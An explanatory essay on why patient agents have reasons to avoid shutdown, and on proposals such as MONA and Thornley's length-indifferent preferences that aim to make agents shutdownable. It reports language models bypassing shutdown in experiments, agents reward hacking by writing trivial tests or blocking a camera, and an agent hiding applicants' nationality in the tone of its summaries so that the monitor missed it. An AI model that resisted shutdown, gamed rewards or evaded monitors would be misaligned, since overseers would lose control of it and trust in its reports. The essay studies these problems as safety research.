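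Suppose the courier robot gets a reward of 1 for each day of deliveries, and its owner plans to switch it off for good after day 10. The robot could spend day 1 disabling its off switch, losing that day's reward but continuing to collect rewards from day 11 on. With a daily discount factor of $\gamma$, those later rewards are worth $\gamma^{10}/(1-\gamma)$ on day 1, which is 0.002 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 3.5 at 0.9 and 90 at 0.99. They are worth less than the lost reward of 1 if $\gamma$ is below about 0.835, so the robot then leaves the switch alone.

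Discounting shrinks the gain from disabling the switch but doesn't eliminate it. If the penalty for disabling the switch were 0.001, even the robot with $\gamma = 0.5$ would do it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley with the same implication. Under its assumptions, an agent that expects to do even slightly better by staying on will reliably block its shutdown when it loses nothing by doing so.

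A cutoff after day 10 would remove the gain entirely, as long as the date is fixed. If the ten-day window instead moved forward each day, it would include day 11 tomorrow.

### How patience affects the choice to shut down

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. By the definition in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), optimal policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions.

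Consider an agent that can either shut down or enter a corridor. From the corridor it moves to one of several rooms, where it stays forever. Each state, including being shut down, pays a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. With $n$ rooms, the probability that shutting down is optimal is

$$1 - \frac{1-\gamma}{2} - \gamma\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

| $\gamma$ | 3 rooms | 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
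| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 5.9% |
| Close to 1 | 25% | 1% |

A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up. If there are three rooms, it has four possible end states, one of which is shutdown. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best of the four, swapping the rewards of shutdown and a room gives a reward function that makes that room best. There are three such swaps, so reward functions that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown three to one. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next state, and has no general tendency to avoid shutdown or to accept it.

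This example illustrates Turner and colleagues' result about larger sets of final states, which applies to agents that maximise average reward, the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes their stronger claim that with $\gamma$ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but that claim is a conjecture. The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally, and they count reward functions, although developers don't pick reward functions at random.

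Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the argument to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Their proof also swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Suppose an agent can shut down at once, or walk through three corridors with no reward to a room where it can stay. If the reward per step is 1 for being off and 0.5 for being in the room, it shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, it walks to the room when $\gamma^3$ is above 0.5, which means $\gamma$ above about 0.79. A less patient agent shuts down under both reward functions.

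The theorems turn this into a probability by assuming that training leaves the rewards of unfamiliar states completely undetermined, so both reward functions are equally likely. Thorstad finds this implausible because current systems learn features that carry over to new situations. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either. The theorems are therefore better evidence that patience strengthens the reasons to avoid shutdown than that any real system will act on those reasons.

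### What an impatient agent can still do

An impatient agent can be dangerous in other ways. Suppose an agent runs a machine that earns 1 a day at normal speed, or 3 a day at a speed that wrecks it after five days. The agent wrecks the machine if its daily $\gamma$ is below about 0.922, which is an effective horizon of 13 days. Any $\gamma$ low enough to protect the off switch in the earlier example would also lead the agent to wreck the machine.

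Some harmful plans bring rewards quickly. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) imagine that an agent trained to make money on a computer discovers it can send ransomware. If victims paid within hours, an agent that cared only about today's income would have enough reason to send it.

An agent can have a motive to avoid shutdown even if its goal is short-term. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models were instructed to complete the task. They would have had the same reason to avoid shutdown if their goal had ended with the last problem.

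### Can short episodes produce long-term goals?

A developer can't simply write a short-term goal into a language model. Training rewards behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different goals.

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes goals about what happens within an episode from goals about what happens after it. He defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes the system to get results. This may be longer than the unit the developer has in mind, such as a single conversation.

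Suppose the courier robot could finish a run by propping the door open for the next delivery. If doing so made the robot late, training would discourage it. If it didn't affect the robot's score, training would neither encourage nor discourage it, so a robot whose goal was to get every future parcel delivered would score as well as one whose goal covered only today's parcels.

Carlsmith discusses two ways a system might acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode. It might learn a goal with no time limit because nothing in training imposed one. Or training might happen to produce a long-term goal that leads the system to seek high reward as a strategy, because doing well now protects its chances of pursuing the goal later. Training would then reinforce the goal along with the good behaviour.

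Both routes are conjectures about how future systems might develop. Current models have resisted shutdown or correction in experiments with artificial settings, but these results don't show that training on short episodes gave the models long-term goals.

Farquhar and colleagues point to some more ordinary ways that an agent trained on short-term goals could still carry out long-term plans. Language models that learn to predict one word at a time can write coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training can produce behaviour that is coherent over many steps. A developer might also give a model a stable character, which could then pursue aims that reinforcement learning never rewarded. And an agent may take the first step of a harmful plan because that step is rewarded immediately, and then be able to complete the plan.

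### Leaving foresight to an overseer

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a way to get useful long-term behaviour from short-sighted training. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent's own discount factor is effectively zero. A courier trained this way would head for the door because the overseer approved of each move towards it.

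MONA targets reward hacks that need several steps. In one test, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 1, and the model's code would pass 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Farquhar and colleagues weighted the test score by 0.1, so the total reward would be 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.1 either way, which removes the reason to make the tests easy.

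In another test, a model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. By design, the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

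The last test was a four-by-four grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates from the data the original team released.

| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
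|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Trivial tests, high measured reward, poor code | Lower measured reward, better code |
| Loans | Scored above 0.4 by using nationality | Reached about 0.4 without using nationality |
| Camera | Hacked in 91.5% of cases, behaved as intended in 7.7% | Hacked in 0.0%, behaved as intended in 99.9% |

In the loan test, the ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The monitor almost never penalised either agent, so its records alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

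The comparison isolates the training method well because both agents received the same feedback at each step. The ordinary agents hacked even though they also received feedback on their first step. But the settings were artificial, and the two language tasks had only two steps each. The researchers told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they say this probably affected what it learned. In the camera test, the agent trained the ordinary way with a neural network learned to hack in two of three trials, and the paper shows the trial with the highest measured reward.

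Farquhar and colleagues use a simple causal model of the two methods to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent only has an incentive to control the current state and reward. The current reward includes the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. A flattering reply is a single step, so MONA does nothing to prevent sycophancy. It also doesn't stop a programming model from writing code that just looks up the expected answers.

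### The limits of the overseer's judgment

MONA makes an agent safer by teaching it only plans an overseer can judge to be good, but this also keeps it from learning good plans the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn that move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance.

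The agent can still do better than the overseer. If the approval matches how well the overseer would do from the next state, the trained agent does at least as well as the overseer in every state, because it takes the best next step given how the overseer would continue and can do the same at the step after that. If the approval is based on an optimal strategy, the agent's policy is optimal too.

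Whether it is worth restricting an agent to short-term goals depends on how often surprising plans turn out to be good. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 5, and a surprising plan with a high measured reward is worth 10 if it is genuine and −1 if it is a hack. The surprising plan is better on average if more than 55% of such plans are genuine. If a hack is worth −1,000 instead, more than 99.5% would have to be genuine. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they considered the possible harm from those systems limited.

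A developer can also choose an intermediate horizon, where the agent optimises over a few steps and relies on approval for the rest. In the camera test, longer horizons made hacking more common but helped the agent when the approval was noisy. The effect can also be abrupt. In one small example from the paper, a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the second step makes a bad path look attractive.

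Approval also must not depend on what the agent's action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues rated each loan summary by giving it to a frozen copy of a model and scoring that model's decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this helped the frozen model make the rewarded decision. Short-sighted training therefore produced a two-step hack in this experiment.

The result conflicts with Liang and colleagues' remedy for chatbots, which was to rate advice after seeing how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight can reduce flattery but again allows hacks that take several steps. They would rather keep the overseer's judgment independent of outcomes and improve it in other ways.

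In practice, an overseer's approval will often come from a learned model. Heath tested learned approval in the camera task, using simple classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or hacking. The best run never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath, an independent researcher, trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once.

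### Not caring how long the run lasts

Other proposals let the agent plan far ahead but remove its interest in extending its own operation. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run ends at shutdown. Between two four-move runs, the courier would prefer one that delivers the parcel over one that doesn't. But it would have no preference between any four-move run and any six-move run, and would choose between the two lengths at random.

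Thornley proves that this, together with some other conditions, makes an agent ignore how likely each length is. Such an agent never gives anything up just to change when shutdown happens. An example adapted from a test question shows what this means for a model drafting a speech.

| | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% chance, score of 4 | 40% chance, score of 9 | 6.0 |
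| Spend effort on delaying shutdown | 30% chance, score of 3 | 70% chance, score of 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximised its expected score would delay shutdown, but one with Thornley's preferences would not change the timing, because delaying makes the speech worse at either length.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function to teach such preferences. The agent repeats the same task many times, and in repetition $i$ it receives

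$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

for collecting a coin of value $c$. Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $n$ is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect at that length. Dividing by $m$ makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The other factor lowers the reward for lengths the agent has chosen too often. With $\lambda = 0.9$, two lengths, and a record of three long runs and one short one, the next long run has a factor of 0.9 and the next short one has 1.11.

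*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested this reward on neural networks in grid worlds and on two language models with about eight billion parameters each. On new grids, agents trained with it scored about 0.75 out of 1 for randomness in their choice of length, the score of an agent that chooses one length 79% of the time. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The agents trained with the new reward also collected 74% of the coins available at each length, compared with 64% to 67% for the others, perhaps because random choices kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

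The language models had trained only on choices between certain outcomes, so questions like the speech example tested whether they had learned something more general.

| | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62%, 30% | 42%, 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likelier choice | 59%, 1% | 53%, 0% |

The second row looks much better than the first, but the average probability matters for an agent that acts many times. If Qwen faced ten such choices and had a 30% chance of paying each time, it would pay at least once about 97% of the time. The Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying would have improved its work at either length. Thornley's theory doesn't call for that reluctance.

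Thorstad objects that this indifference can reduce performance by an unlimited amount. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 1,000, the agent chooses the short run half the time and gets about 500 fewer coins on average than if it always chose the long one. The measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. With two possible lengths, the agent still gets at least half of what it could, but with ten it might get little more than a tenth.

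*Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges this limit of the measure. Thornley argues that agents can still be useful when they can't simply choose how long they run, as in most real uses, but the experiments haven't tested this yet. The experiments also don't show whether developers can instil the preference more reliably than good goals. If they can't, the preference would be a poor safeguard for an agent whose goals had gone wrong.

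A simpler proposal is to limit an agent's utility function in time so that the agent prefers to shut down after a certain period. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* credits this idea to Dalrymple (2022). For example, the courier could earn rewards for deliveries until midnight on Friday and lose 0.01 for every hour it ran after that, so from midnight on it would score higher by shutting down than by running.

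But if someone tried to switch the robot off on Wednesday, it would still stand to lose two days of deliveries. On Friday evening it would have no reason to avoid damage that mattered only on Saturday. If the reward depended on the robot's own clock, the robot could also gain reward by setting the clock back. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists three approaches to shutdown as having experimental support, and Dalrymple's proposal is not one of them.

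### Asking language models about delayed rewards

Researchers have measured language models' time preferences by asking them the kind of question psychologists ask people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and various sums 1 to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve closely fit the answers of OpenAI's GPT‑4o. As model size increased, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse.

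The shape of the curve matters most at long delays. Suppose a model values 2,000 dollars in a year the same as 1,000 dollars now. The equivalent amount in five years would be 32,000 dollars on an exponential curve but only 6,000 on a hyperbolic one. The study therefore interprets the result as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future.

An older study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), found that every model it tested discounted delayed money more steeply than people do. It used sums up to 1,000 dollars and delays from one month to 50 years. The two findings are compatible because a discount curve can be both hyperbolic and steep, and the studies tested different sets of models.

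It is unclear how much such answers reveal about what a model would do as an agent. A language model has no use for 1,000 dollars, so its choices may mostly reflect what people have written about money. Its answers also don't have to match the discount factor used in its training, which is usually 1. One-off choices can't show whether a model would stick to a plan.

A better test would give a model a long task with a quick partial result and a slower complete one, then compare its actions with its stated preferences. The shutdown questions in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* don't test actions either, because they measure the probability a model gives to each written option. Schlatter and colleagues did observe actions, and found that adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced GPT-5's resistance to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. A fixed discount curve wouldn't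 predict such large changes from one added instruction.
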